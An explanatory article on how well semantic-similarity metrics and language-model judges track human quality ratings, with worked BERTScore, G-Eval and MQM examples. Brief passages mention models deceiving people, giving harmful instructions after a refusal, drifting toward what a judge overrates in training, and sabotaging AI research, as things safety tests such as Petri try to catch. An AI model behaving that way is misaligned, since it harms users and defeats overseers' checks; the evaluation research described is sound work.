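# Do language models match human quality ratings better than semantic-similarity metrics, and how far can AI evaluators be trusted?

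## The question and the three ways of scoring a text

A person, a formula or a language model can score machine-written text. Human ratings are the standard, but they are slow to collect and cost money, and a developer who changes a translation system or a chatbot every week has thousands of outputs to score each time. For two decades developers therefore relied on formulas that compare the text with a trusted example, at first by shared words and later by similarity in meaning. Since 2023, many have instead prompted a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4 to act as a judge. Researchers test both the formulas and the language models by checking how closely their scores follow human scores.

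### One question, two answers

Suppose a customer asks, "When does the pharmacy close on Saturdays?", and the trusted answer is "The pharmacy closes at six in the evening on Saturdays." One chatbot replies, "On Saturdays you can shop there until 6 p.m." Another replies, "The pharmacy closes at nine in the evening on Saturdays."

Anyone who knows the opening hours would mark the paraphrase right and the near-copy wrong. A metric that counts shared words scores the near-copy higher, because it repeats nine of the trusted answer's ten words and the paraphrase repeats only two. A metric built on meaning should narrow the gap, because it represents "6 p.m." and "six in the evening" with similar sets of numbers. But it also represents "six" and "nine" similarly, and the rest of the near-copy matches word for word, so the wrong answer would probably still score higher. A language model acting as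 judge gets the question, the trusted answer and the reply, with an instruction to decide whether the reply is correct. It should pass the paraphrase and fail the near-copy.

The pharmacy is fictional, but Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) gave real examples of both kinds in *BERTScore*. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations by closeness to the reference, with rank 1 the closest, using human scores, BERTScore (their own meaning-based metric) and BLEU (which counts shared words). Then they looked for translations whose ranks differed sharply.

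| Change from the reference | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" for "Monday" (wrong) | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| "English" for "the German language" (wrong) | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "several variables play a role" for "multiple variables at play" (right) | 30 | 446 | 552 |
| "Hungarian view" for "opinion in Hungary" (right) | 23 | 96 | 465 |

BERTScore's rank was close to the human rank for the "Hungarian view" translation but far from it for the other three. Zhang and colleagues chose these translations because their rankings disagreed, so the table shows which mistakes occur but not how often. Similar mistakes occur outside translation. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), a study of explanations generated from software project records, rejected both word-counting and meaning-based metrics because they marked down valid paraphrases and missed the difference between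 a file limit of 50MB and one of 500MB.

The judge may not succeed as expected, though. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing amounts of factual error in answers and found that model judges generally tracked the errors less well than other techniques did. One of those techniques splits the answer into sentences and passes each to a smaller model trained to recognise whether one statement follows from another. A judge can also grade wrongly when the reference contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) traced a class of grading failures to this conflict by replacing correct references with false ones, such as Joyce John II in place of Gianluigi Buffon. In the pharmacy's case, a judge that had learned last year's opening hours in training might mark the wrong reply correct.

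### What each evaluator works from

A human rating is a score, label or preference that a person gives to a text. Translation researchers ask raters for a number from 0 to 100, or pay professionals to mark every error and its severity. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) converts such marks into a score by counting a minor error as one, a major error as five and a critical error as ten. It also uses a measure of how much a person had to edit the translation to repair it. For chatbots, people more often compare two answers and pick the better one. These forms of rating measure slightly different things, and Rei and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the three kinds of translation rating.

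A reference is a trusted answer, usually written by a person, that a metric compares with an output. One reference often has to stand in for every acceptable answer, and a poor one makes the score misleading. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites a study of news summaries in which new references by freelance writers brought the scores of the same word-counting metric closer to people's ratings of faithfulness.

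An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a word or a passage. Training leads the network to compute similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts, such as "six" and "nine". Older methods gave each word one fixed list, while BERT, the network that BERTScore uses, computes a new one for each sentence in which the word appears.

BERT is a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, and so is GPT-4. The kinds of evaluator therefore differ less in their machinery than in what researchers take out of it:

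- A **semantic-similarity metric**, such as BERTScore or YiSi-1, takes the embeddings of the output and the reference and computes how close they lie. No human rating enters the formula.
- A **trained metric**, such as COMET or MetricX, adds a component fitted to past human ratings, so that its output is a prediction of the rating a person would give. In *BLEURT* (2020) the addition is a single linear layer on top of BERT, and a few thousand rated examples typically suffice to adjust both.
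- A **model judge** is a general-purpose language model with a prompt. It generates a score, a verdict or a preference as text, and it can do so with or without a reference.

Published comparisons do not always separate the three ways of scoring. For example, Oliva and colleagues classify BLEURT as a semantic-similarity metric, although its developers trained it on human ratings. How a metric is classified changes how large the language-model judges' advantage looks, as the 2023 translation results below show.

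### From BLEU to prompted judges

BLEU appeared in 2002, for translation. It counts the n-grams (runs of one, two, three or more consecutive words) that the output shares with the reference, and it lowers the score of very short outputs. ROUGE (2004) applied similar counting to summaries. Both were easy enough to run after every change to a system, and both are still in use. It was clear early on that they handled paraphrase poorly. METEOR, another translation metric, tried to fix this with word stems, synonym lists and paraphrase tables, but somebody has to compile those for each language, and the full set existed for only five.

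Embeddings removed the need for the lists. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference. YiSi-1 and some other metrics had already compared embeddings of single words. In 2019, BERTScore introduced word embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence. Across the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, it followed human ratings better than the metrics then in use.

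Closeness in meaning is only a stand-in for quality, however, and translation systems were improving fast. In the 2019 round of WMT, the annual translation competition whose organisers also test metrics, every metric entered agreed poorly with people on individual sentences, and the metrics did worst at ranking the strongest systems. Rei and colleagues responded by training COMET directly on human ratings and giving it the source text as well as the reference. Metrics had been trained on human ratings since at least 2014, but the new pretrained networks gave them a much better starting point. This approach requires someone to collect the ratings, and a metric trained on news translations may do badly on other kinds of text. *BLEURT* calls the need for a sizeable amount of matching data "less than ideal" in a metric meant to carry over to new tasks.

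Chatbots then made it harder to score a text against a reference, because a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, for example, has no single right answer. Collecting human ratings for every sort of request would take too long. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers to 80 open-ended questions and checked its choices against those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

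In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) prompted GPT-4 to score translations from 0 to 100. They then checked whether GPT-4 ranked each pair of translation systems in the same order as professional annotators had. It did so for 89.8% of pairs, about five percentage points more than the best trained metric and about twelve more than BERTScore, a semantic-similarity metric. On individual sentences, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators slightly less than the top metrics did.

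The results that made the reputation of model judges date from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, all since superseded. Newer judges are more capable, so the early figures might understate what a judge can do today, but the answers being compared have changed too. In 2023 they came from models as far apart as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, and GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two models were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. Developers today often compare two strong models that differ only slightly, which is the kind of comparison where GPT-4's agreement with people was lowest.

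The figures also do not apply to every language model. Kocmi and Federmann got near-random scores from the smaller GPT-3 models and useful ones only from GPT-3.5 upwards. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that the early studies do not settle whether small, locally run judges are reliable.

### Closer to people, and close enough

Papers that favour model judges tend to conflate two questions: whether a judge agrees with people more than a metric does, and whether it agrees with them enough for somebody to act on its scores. Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* reviews an early study in which GPT-3.5 scored summaries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 with human ratings, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Those correlations were higher than those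 of ROUGE and BERTScore on both sets of summaries. But any single expert had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 with the experts' average, so GPT-3.5 was still a poor replacement for an expert.

More recent work gives the same mixed picture. On statistics problems, *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that every model judge agreed with human scores far more closely than any traditional metric did, including BERTScore. That settles the comparison for one kind of task, but not how far model judges can be trusted. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies that report a correlation between a model judge and medical or other experts. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

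Among the older metrics, those based on meaning do not always beat those based on word counts. *BenGER* (2026) compared several of them with human grades on 45 solutions to German legal problems. BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with the grades and METEOR 0.72, while similarity between sentence embeddings had only 0.32. Part of the explanation is that the graders used a rubric built on the same reference solution as the metrics, so they likely gave some credit for matching its wording.

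A judge's agreement with people can also depend on which people rated the texts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from experts and crowdworkers. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups seem to have valued different things, so a single agreement figure for that judge would mean little unless the group were named.

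### What rests on the scores

Leaderboards are the most visible use of model judges. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) ranks 34 models on questions whose answers are lists of facts, and a model judge decides whether each item is correct. A model judge makes sense here because an exact-match rule would reject "NE Patriots" where the reference has "New England Patriots". ROUGE is used only to pair each item with its most likely counterpart before the judge evaluates it. A systematic error by the judge would directly affect the ranking.

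The same error can grow when a judge's scores are used in training, because the system changes in response to them and can drift towards whatever the judge overrates. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes research agents that learn from a reward based partly on a model judge's scores, which range from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists many such schemes, including a translation system in which one model alternates between producing translations and judging them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that training on a judge's scores can amplify even small systematic biases.

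Safety testing now relies on model judges too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a toolbox called Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates a situation that might lead the new model to misbehave, for example by deceiving someone or helping with a harmful request, and a judge model then scores the transcript for misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Semantic-similarity metrics can't score these transcripts because there is no reference text to compare them with. What matters here is therefore how often the judge agrees with a careful human reader, not whether it outperforms BERTScore.

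## How semantic-similarity metrics compute a score

BERTScore computes a score using only two texts, an output and a reference. Most other semantic-similarity metrics use variations of the same short calculation, and their strengths and mistakes both result from it.

### BERTScore step by step

The metric first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT then computes an embedding for each token in the context of its sentence. Each layer of the network produces a new set of embeddings. Zhang and colleagues found that embeddings from intermediate layers agreed with human ratings better than those from the last layers, and they chose layer 17 of the 24-layer network they recommend for English.

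Next, BERTScore compares every reference token with every output token by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. These values form a table with a row for each reference token and a column for each output token.

Each token then takes its best match in the other text, whatever the other tokens take. This is greedy matching. The average over the reference tokens is recall, which measures how much of the reference the output covers. The average over the output tokens is precision, which measures how much of the output has a counterpart in the reference. With $S_{ij}$ for the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the table, $m$ for the number of reference tokens and $n$ for the number of output tokens, the formulas are:

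$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j} S_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i} S_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Zhang and colleagues recommend F1, which combines the two, as the score to report.

Suppose the reference is "closes at six" and the output is "shuts at six sharp", with these invented similarities:

| | shuts | at | six | sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **closes** | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
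| **at** | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| **six** | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, so recall is 0.90. The highest values in the columns are the same three plus 0.40 for "sharp", so precision is 0.775. F1 is 0.83.

Suppose the wrong answer is "shuts at nine", and "nine" has a similarity of 0.85 to "six", with everything else unchanged. (In a real calculation, changing one word would shift all the embeddings a little.) Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.87. The wrong answer scores higher than the right one because a harmless extra word lowers the score more than a wrong hour does.

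BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. The weighting can't correct a similarity that is too high to begin with. Even if "six" carried all the weight, recall for the wrong answer would fall only from 0.95 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues found small, uneven gains from the weighting in translation and a clearer gain in image captioning.

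Raw scores also fall in a narrow part of the scale, so a score of 0.85 means little to someone who doesn't know what two unrelated sentences would get. To make the scores easier to interpret, Zhang and colleagues paired a million random sentences in each language, took the average score $b$ of these unrelated pairs, and rescaled each score $s$ to $(s-b)/(1-b)$. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the outputs.

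### Other ways to compare embeddings

YiSi-1 predates BERTScore, which adopted part of its design, including weighting words by importance. YiSi-1 can also use a semantic parse, an analysis of who did what to whom, so that the score reflects sentence structure as well as vocabulary. In 2019, shortly after BERTScore appeared, YiSi-1's developer replaced its fixed word embeddings with BERT's, which made the two metrics more similar.

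MoverScore changes the matching. Under greedy matching, several tokens can claim the same partner, so an output that repeated "six" three times would get credit for each copy. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, treated the comparison as a transport problem instead. Every token, or every pair of neighbouring tokens, holds a share of its text's total weight. The metric looks for the cheapest way to move the output's weight onto the reference:

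$$\min_{F}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of output token $i$ and reference token $j$, and $F_{ij}$ is the weight moved between them. All the weight must be moved to reference tokens, so three copies of "six" would have to share one reference token or have their weight moved to more distant ones.

The more careful matching seems to have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt MoverScore piece by piece and tested it on translations into English. Its gains came mainly from using a version of BERT with extra training on recognising whether one sentence follows from another, and from the way it combined several of BERT's layers. With all of MoverScore's other improvements in place, its matching had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores of German-to-English sentences, and greedy matching had 0.72. Zhang and colleagues were testing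 a rival to their own metric, but they used its released code.

SemScore (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) computes one embedding for the whole output and one for the whole reference, then takes the cosine between them, without matching tokens. The embeddings come from a network trained on a billion sentence pairs. In the paper's motivating example, a chatbot is asked what people say when someone arrives safely. The reference is "Glad you made it safe and sound", and the chatbot wrote "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues". A human rater gave this answer the top grade, but its ROUGE score was 0.14 out of 1. Whole-text embeddings can place the two sentences close together. The drawback is that a single wrong detail may barely change an embedding, because one list of numbers represents the entire text.

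### Where closeness in meaning and quality part

Negation is a hard case for all of these metrics because one short word reverses the meaning and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) held translations fixed and altered their references in controlled ways, using 705 English passages translated into German, Chinese and Korean. Adding or removing a negation lowered BERTScore by 0.011 on average, while typos in 30% of the reference, which leave the meaning intact, lowered it by 0.068. BERTScore does register negation, since the score moved the wrong way after only 5% of the negation changes, but a drop of 0.011 is easily lost among ordinary differences in wording.

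Whole-text embeddings have the same weakness. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence about fighting obesity with a close paraphrase and with its own negation, and most general-purpose embedding models do not score the paraphrase clearly higher. That is a single example, but *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports that a reference answer and its negation also remained highly similar under another embedding model. These results cast doubt on Aynetdinov and Akbik's suggestion that a negative SemScore implies opposite meanings.

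BERTScore handles numbers poorly because its tokeniser splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", and its formula doesn't recombine them into a quantity. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *FinNuE* that BERTScore gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences in which one reports a 2% rise in revenue and the other a 20% rise. It also rates "4%" as closer to "40%" than to "3.56%".

They then altered numbers in thousands of financial sentences. When the changes were random, BERTScore rated the version with the nearest number above the one with the farthest in 92% of cases, a fairly good result, though this test compares only extremes. In a harder test, they altered a number in each of two different sentences and asked which alteration was smaller. BERTScore was right 67% of the time for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones such as shifting a decimal. Guessing would give 50%. The 48% may understate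 BERTScore's accuracy because the test appears to compare numerals without their units, so rewriting 110 million as 0.11 billion would count as a large change even though the amount is the same. A version of BERT with further training on financial documents did no better.

Swapping words within a sentence is even harder to detect, because every token still has an exact match. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". It scored a true paraphrase above a false one 69% of the time, down from 76% on ordinary pairs of questions. BLEU fell from 71% to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Contextual embeddings therefore carry some information about word order, but not enough to rely on.

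These metrics can also give a low score to a valid answer that is worded differently from the reference. In Zhang and colleagues' set of 560 translations, one gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in. It ranked 124th by human ratings and 551st by BERTScore.

Fluent text on the right subject can get a respectable score even when it is wrong. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tests models on Greek school examinations, reports a BERTScore of 0.70 for a completely wrong mathematics answer. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so 0.70 alone would be weak evidence, but it was also about the average score on that set of exams. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of recovering language from brain recordings, even fixed outputs that did not depend on the recordings earned non-trivial BERTScores.

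Using a similarity metric assumes that the reference is good. If an output is better than its reference, it loses points for every improvement. WMT annotators mark errors in the human references as well as in the machine translations. Kim and colleagues found that the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of reference passages had at least one marked error, though part of that spread reflects how strict the annotators were.

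Flawed references distort comparisons of individual translations more than comparisons of whole systems, because averaging scores over many passages hides a good deal of the damage. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems with clean references and again with damaged ones. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two of the 36 pairs of systems changed order.

Some criteria do not appear in a reference, which is one acceptable text that doesn't show which properties made it acceptable. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with separate human ratings of meaning and grammar in shortened texts. BERTScore's recall correlated at 0.64 with the meaning ratings but only 0.29 with the grammar ratings. Its precision correlated at 0.36 with meaning and 0.47 with grammar.

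Coherence should be even harder to score because greedy matching ignores position, so a summary with its sentences shuffled would probably lose few points. Oliva and colleagues note reports that these metrics fail to capture relations between sentences in long texts. Safety is also hard to score. If the reference is a polite refusal, an output that repeats the refusal and then gives the dangerous instructions has perfect recall. Its precision would fall, but no more than if it had added harmless padding of the same length.

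### Metrics trained on human ratings

A trained metric starts from the same kind of embeddings but replaces the fixed formula with one fitted to human scores. COMET encodes the source $s$, the translation $h$ and the reference $r$ separately and averages the token embeddings of each into a single embedding. It then joins several combinations of them into one long list of numbers:

$$[\,h;\ r;\ h\odot s;\ h\odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,]$$

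The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two embeddings position by position, and the bars give the size of the difference at each position. A small neural network turns the list into a score. Training reduces the average squared difference between that score and the one a person gave, at first by adjusting only the small network and later by adjusting the encoder too.

Rei and colleagues trained one version of COMET on 173,000 translations scored by how much editing they needed, and another on 12,000 translations with their errors marked. The two did about equally well on most language pairs from English. A third version was trained on ranked pairs of translations, learning to place the better translation closer to the source and the reference than the worse one. COMET also has a reference-free form, which *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes as the same model with the reference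 left out of the input.

Cosine similarity gives every dimension of an embedding equal weight. A trained network such as COMET can give extra weight to the dimensions that change when "not" appears, if the raters marked down negation errors and the training data contained enough of them. BERTScore misses a detail because of its formula, but whether COMET misses it depends on the training data and could differ between versions.

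The newest trained metrics also use the same kind of language model as model judges. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, took Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model from Google, and replaced its text generation with a component that outputs a number. They trained it on public WMT data to predict two kinds of human quality score. The resulting metric, MetricX-25, has the same underlying network as a judge built on Gemma 3 but differs in this training and its numerical output.

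Kim and colleagues' experiment shows how far the two families differ. For BERTScore and two trained metrics, the table gives the share of passages in which an unchanged translation scored higher after the researchers damaged the reference (xCOMET is a later relative of COMET).

| Damage to the reference | BERTScore | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Negation added or removed | 5% | 7% | 4% |
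| Translation into a third language | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Different names | 95% | 27% | 23% |

The trained metrics do worse with a reference in the wrong language, probably because their multilingual encoders give similar embeddings to a sentence and its translation. This is arguably not a fault, since the reference still has the right meaning.

The 95% figure for names is hard to explain. Putting a wrong name into the reference should make it less like a correct translation, yet chrF, which counts shared characters, rose by 43 points out of 100 on average. An effect that large in the wrong direction might come from how the test was built, so I would not rely on the exact figure until somebody reproduces it.

 

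The gap between the families probably holds despite that doubt, since all three metrics used the same damaged references. But the trained metrics are still unreliable on names. When only one name changed, xCOMET's score rose in 38% of passages and MetricX-24's in 30%. Kim and colleagues found that real references with a name error usually have exactly one.

A claim about "semantic metrics" can therefore be true of BERTScore but false of COMET. If a study groups the two together and reports that model judges beat them, the judges may have outperformed only untrained metrics such as BERTScore.

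### An encoder trained to mark answers right or wrong

The same method can produce a grader for questions with definite answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trains a BERT-style encoder with 210 million parameters to output the probability that an answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer.

To produce training data, 36 open-weight models answered questions from 15 benchmarks covering multiple choice, questions about a passage, and mathematics. A larger language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, marked each answer right or wrong. The encoder was trained on about a million of these marks, from seven of the benchmarks. It therefore learned from a model's judgments rather than people's, though eleven people checked a sample of the marks and agreed with 97.5% of them.

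The table shows how often four graders' marks matched Nemotron's on six of the benchmarks. The pattern rule extracts the text after "Final answer:" and compares it with the reference. Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 are general-purpose models used as judges.

| Benchmark | Used in training | Pattern rule | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | yes | 88.1% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
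| SQuAD-v2 (passage) | yes | 72.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| MATH (mathematics) | yes | 73.3% | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| CoQA (passage) | no | 67.0% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP (passage) | no | 77.0% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | no | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.8% | 92.5% |

The encoder roughly matches judges about 60 times its size, but its clearest lead is on a benchmark it was trained on. On each of the other eight benchmarks, at least one of the two judges was more accurate, by 0.3 to 4.3 points. The encoder also had an advantage because it learned from the same model that supplied the correct marks. Both judges are small by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show how the encoder would perform against the strongest ones.

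The main argument for it is that it needs little computation. It grades an answer in about 200 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and training took about 20 hours of GPU time. A tenth of the training data was enough for multiple choice and mathematics. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict required more computation but did not improve their accuracy.

In the same comparison, BLEURT, the older trained metric, had an accuracy of 15.1% on the easy science questions of ARC-Easy. A grader that failed every answer would get about the same accuracy, because the models had answered about 85% of those questions correctly. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a pass, and almost all of BLEURT's scores seem to have fallen below that. The result shows that BLEURT's scale doesn't suit that cut-off, but not whether BLEURT ranks right answers above wrong ones.

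So far the encoder covers mainly English questions with checkable answers, and its developers leave summaries, translations and other open-ended writing to later work. They also trained a version without the question, using only the answer and the reference as input, as BERTScore does. Accuracy stayed at 93.9% in mathematics and slipped from 97.7% to 97.3% in multiple choice. It fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on questions about a passage, because the question is often needed there to judge whether a differently worded answer is acceptable.

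## How a language model is made to judge

A general-purpose language model has no built-in scale for quality, so the user has to write an instruction, decide what else goes into the prompt and choose how to turn the reply into a number. These choices can change how closely the model's ratings match people's as much as switching to another model would.

### From a prompt to a number

A complete prompt for grading one of the pharmacy replies could be this short:

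> Below are a customer's question, a trusted answer and a reply to rate. Rate the accuracy of the reply from 0 to 5. Give 5 if every fact agrees with the trusted answer, 3 if a minor detail differs, and 0 if the reply would mislead the customer. Ignore wording and length. Write only the number.
>
> Question: When does the pharmacy close on Saturdays?
>
> Trusted answer: The pharmacy closes at six in the evening on Saturdays.
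>
> Reply to rate: On Saturdays you can shop there until 6 p.m.

The criterion here is accuracy, and the descriptions of 5, 3 and 0 form the rubric. Without the trusted answer, the model could not check the opening hours and might give a high score to any confident reply. In translation and summarisation, the prompt usually includes the source text, so the judge can check the output against the source and may not need a reference.

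This prompt is pointwise: the judge scores one output at a time, and a developer averages the scores to rate the whole system. With a pairwise prompt, the judge picks the better of two outputs, sometimes with the option of a tie, and a system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. With an error-listing prompt, the judge must list every mistake in the output, and a short program adds up a penalty for each.

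A single score often covers several criteria. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, but the judge gives only one number from 0 to 100. A 70 could mean a clear answer with a factual error or an accurate answer that is hard to follow.

### G-Eval's weighted score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used a separate prompt for each criterion by which summaries were judged: coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Each prompt defines its criterion, and the model writes the steps to follow, such as finding the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. Without the steps, GPT-4's rank correlation with human ratings of summaries fell slightly, from 0.514 to 0.500.

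The better-known part of the method concerns the number. Models usually answer with a whole number even when the prompt asks for decimals, and on a scale of 1 to 5 they may answer 3 most of the time. Many outputs therefore tie. But before a language model writes a score, it computes a probability for every score it could write. G-Eval multiplies each possible score $s_i$ by its probability $p(s_i)$ and adds up the results:

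$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose the model computes these probabilities for two summaries:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary A** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.35 |
| **Summary B** | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.65 |

For summary A, the sum is 0.10 + 1.80 + 1.20 + 0.25 = 3.35. If the model wrote only its most likely score, both summaries would get a 3. The weighted scores differ because the model puts most of the remaining probability above 3 for summary A and below 3 for summary B.

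OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked for each score 20 times and used the frequencies instead. The weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. It lowered GPT-4's Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. Tau counts the pairs of summaries that the judge and the human raters put in the same or the opposite order, and a tie counts as neither. Liu and colleagues argue that the unweighted judge got a higher tau because it left the closest pairs tied.

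### Judges that list errors

Kocmi and Federmann's GPT-4 judge, GEMBA, scores translations from 0 to 100. A developer can't tell from a score of 60 what is wrong with a translation, so in *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) Kocmi and Federmann had GPT-4 list the errors instead. MQM stands for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme that professional annotators use to mark errors by type and severity.

The prompt contains the source text, the translation, a list of error categories and definitions of critical, major and minor errors, but no reference translation. It always includes the same three annotated translations as examples, so the method works for any pair of languages. In the German example, the translation leaves out "the account holder", which is a major error, and has one other major error and two minor ones. A critical error usually counts for 25 penalty points, a major one for 5 and a minor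 one for 1, so this translation gets 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 12.

Listing errors did not make GPT-4 better at ranking translation systems. With the list, it put 89.4% of the system pairs in a 2022 test set in the same order as professional annotators had, compared with 89.8% when it gave only scores. The advantage of the list is that a person can check each error. To make checking easier, *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) changed the prompt so that the judge explains every error it reports.

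The error categories listed in the prompt affect which errors the judge reports. An early version included "locale convention", for mistakes in things like dates and currencies, and GPT-3.5 put 32% of all its reported errors there. In one case, it marked "Euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about a ticket price. When Kocmi and Federmann deleted the category, GPT-3.5 reported about half of these errors under other categories and stopped reporting the rest. Its accuracy in matching human rankings rose from 81.3% to 83.0% for Czech and German, but fell from 89.8% to 86.5% on the 2022 test set.

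*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested such choices on much newer models. Three professional linguists each marked the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. The study compared the judges' lists of errors with the linguists' using F1, which here combines the share of the errors marked by the linguists that a judge found with the share of the errors it reported that the linguists had also marked.

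| Prompt for GPT-5.2 | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 27.0 |
| Full definitions of the error types | 31.2 |
| Brief description of the task | 34.2 |
| Full definitions with short examples of errors | 39.3 |
| Brief description with two annotated translations | 45.7 |
| *One linguist compared with the others* | *45.5* |

Long definitions helped only when they came with examples, and the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Several linguists had agreed on the annotations in the two example translations, which together covered most types and severities of error. Using examples from ordinary WMT annotations instead lowered F1 to 37.0, compared with 39.3 with no annotated translations.

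The choice of model made a similar difference. With the best prompt, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 48.7. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 24.6 because it reported more than twice as many errors per translation as a linguist. Merging the error lists from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised F1 to 52.1. Judging 10,000 translations costs about $1,720 with the merged lists, about $85 with GPT-5.4 alone and about $48,920 with a professional linguist.

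These judges match linguists at finding errors, but not at choosing which of two translations is better overall. The merged judge agreed with the linguists' choice 69.3% of the time, while another linguist agreed 75.3% of the time. Popov and colleagues developed their prompts on English-to-Russian translations, so other languages are a fairer test. On English-to-German, the merged judge's F1 was 39.7, against 32.5 for GEMBA-MQM. On English-to-Italian it was 18.2, below the 22.7 of a simple prompt adapted from the human annotators' guidelines. The English-to-Italian annotators had marked far fewer errors, which lowers the F1 of a judge that reports many.

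### Scale, reference and comparison

The designer of a judge that gives scores must first choose a scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the students' average and the models' average with the intraclass correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it is lower when the two sets of scores differ by a constant amount, and it reaches 1 only if they are identical. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale.

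The 0-to-5 scale's lead over the 0-to-100 scale is small and did not hold for every task. The 0-to-100 scale did best for rating sentence similarity and the 0-to-10 scale for open-ended chat questions, though each result rests on only 25 items. The 0-to-10 scale's weak overall result may come partly from the students, since agreement among the six men was 0.836 on that scale and 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale.

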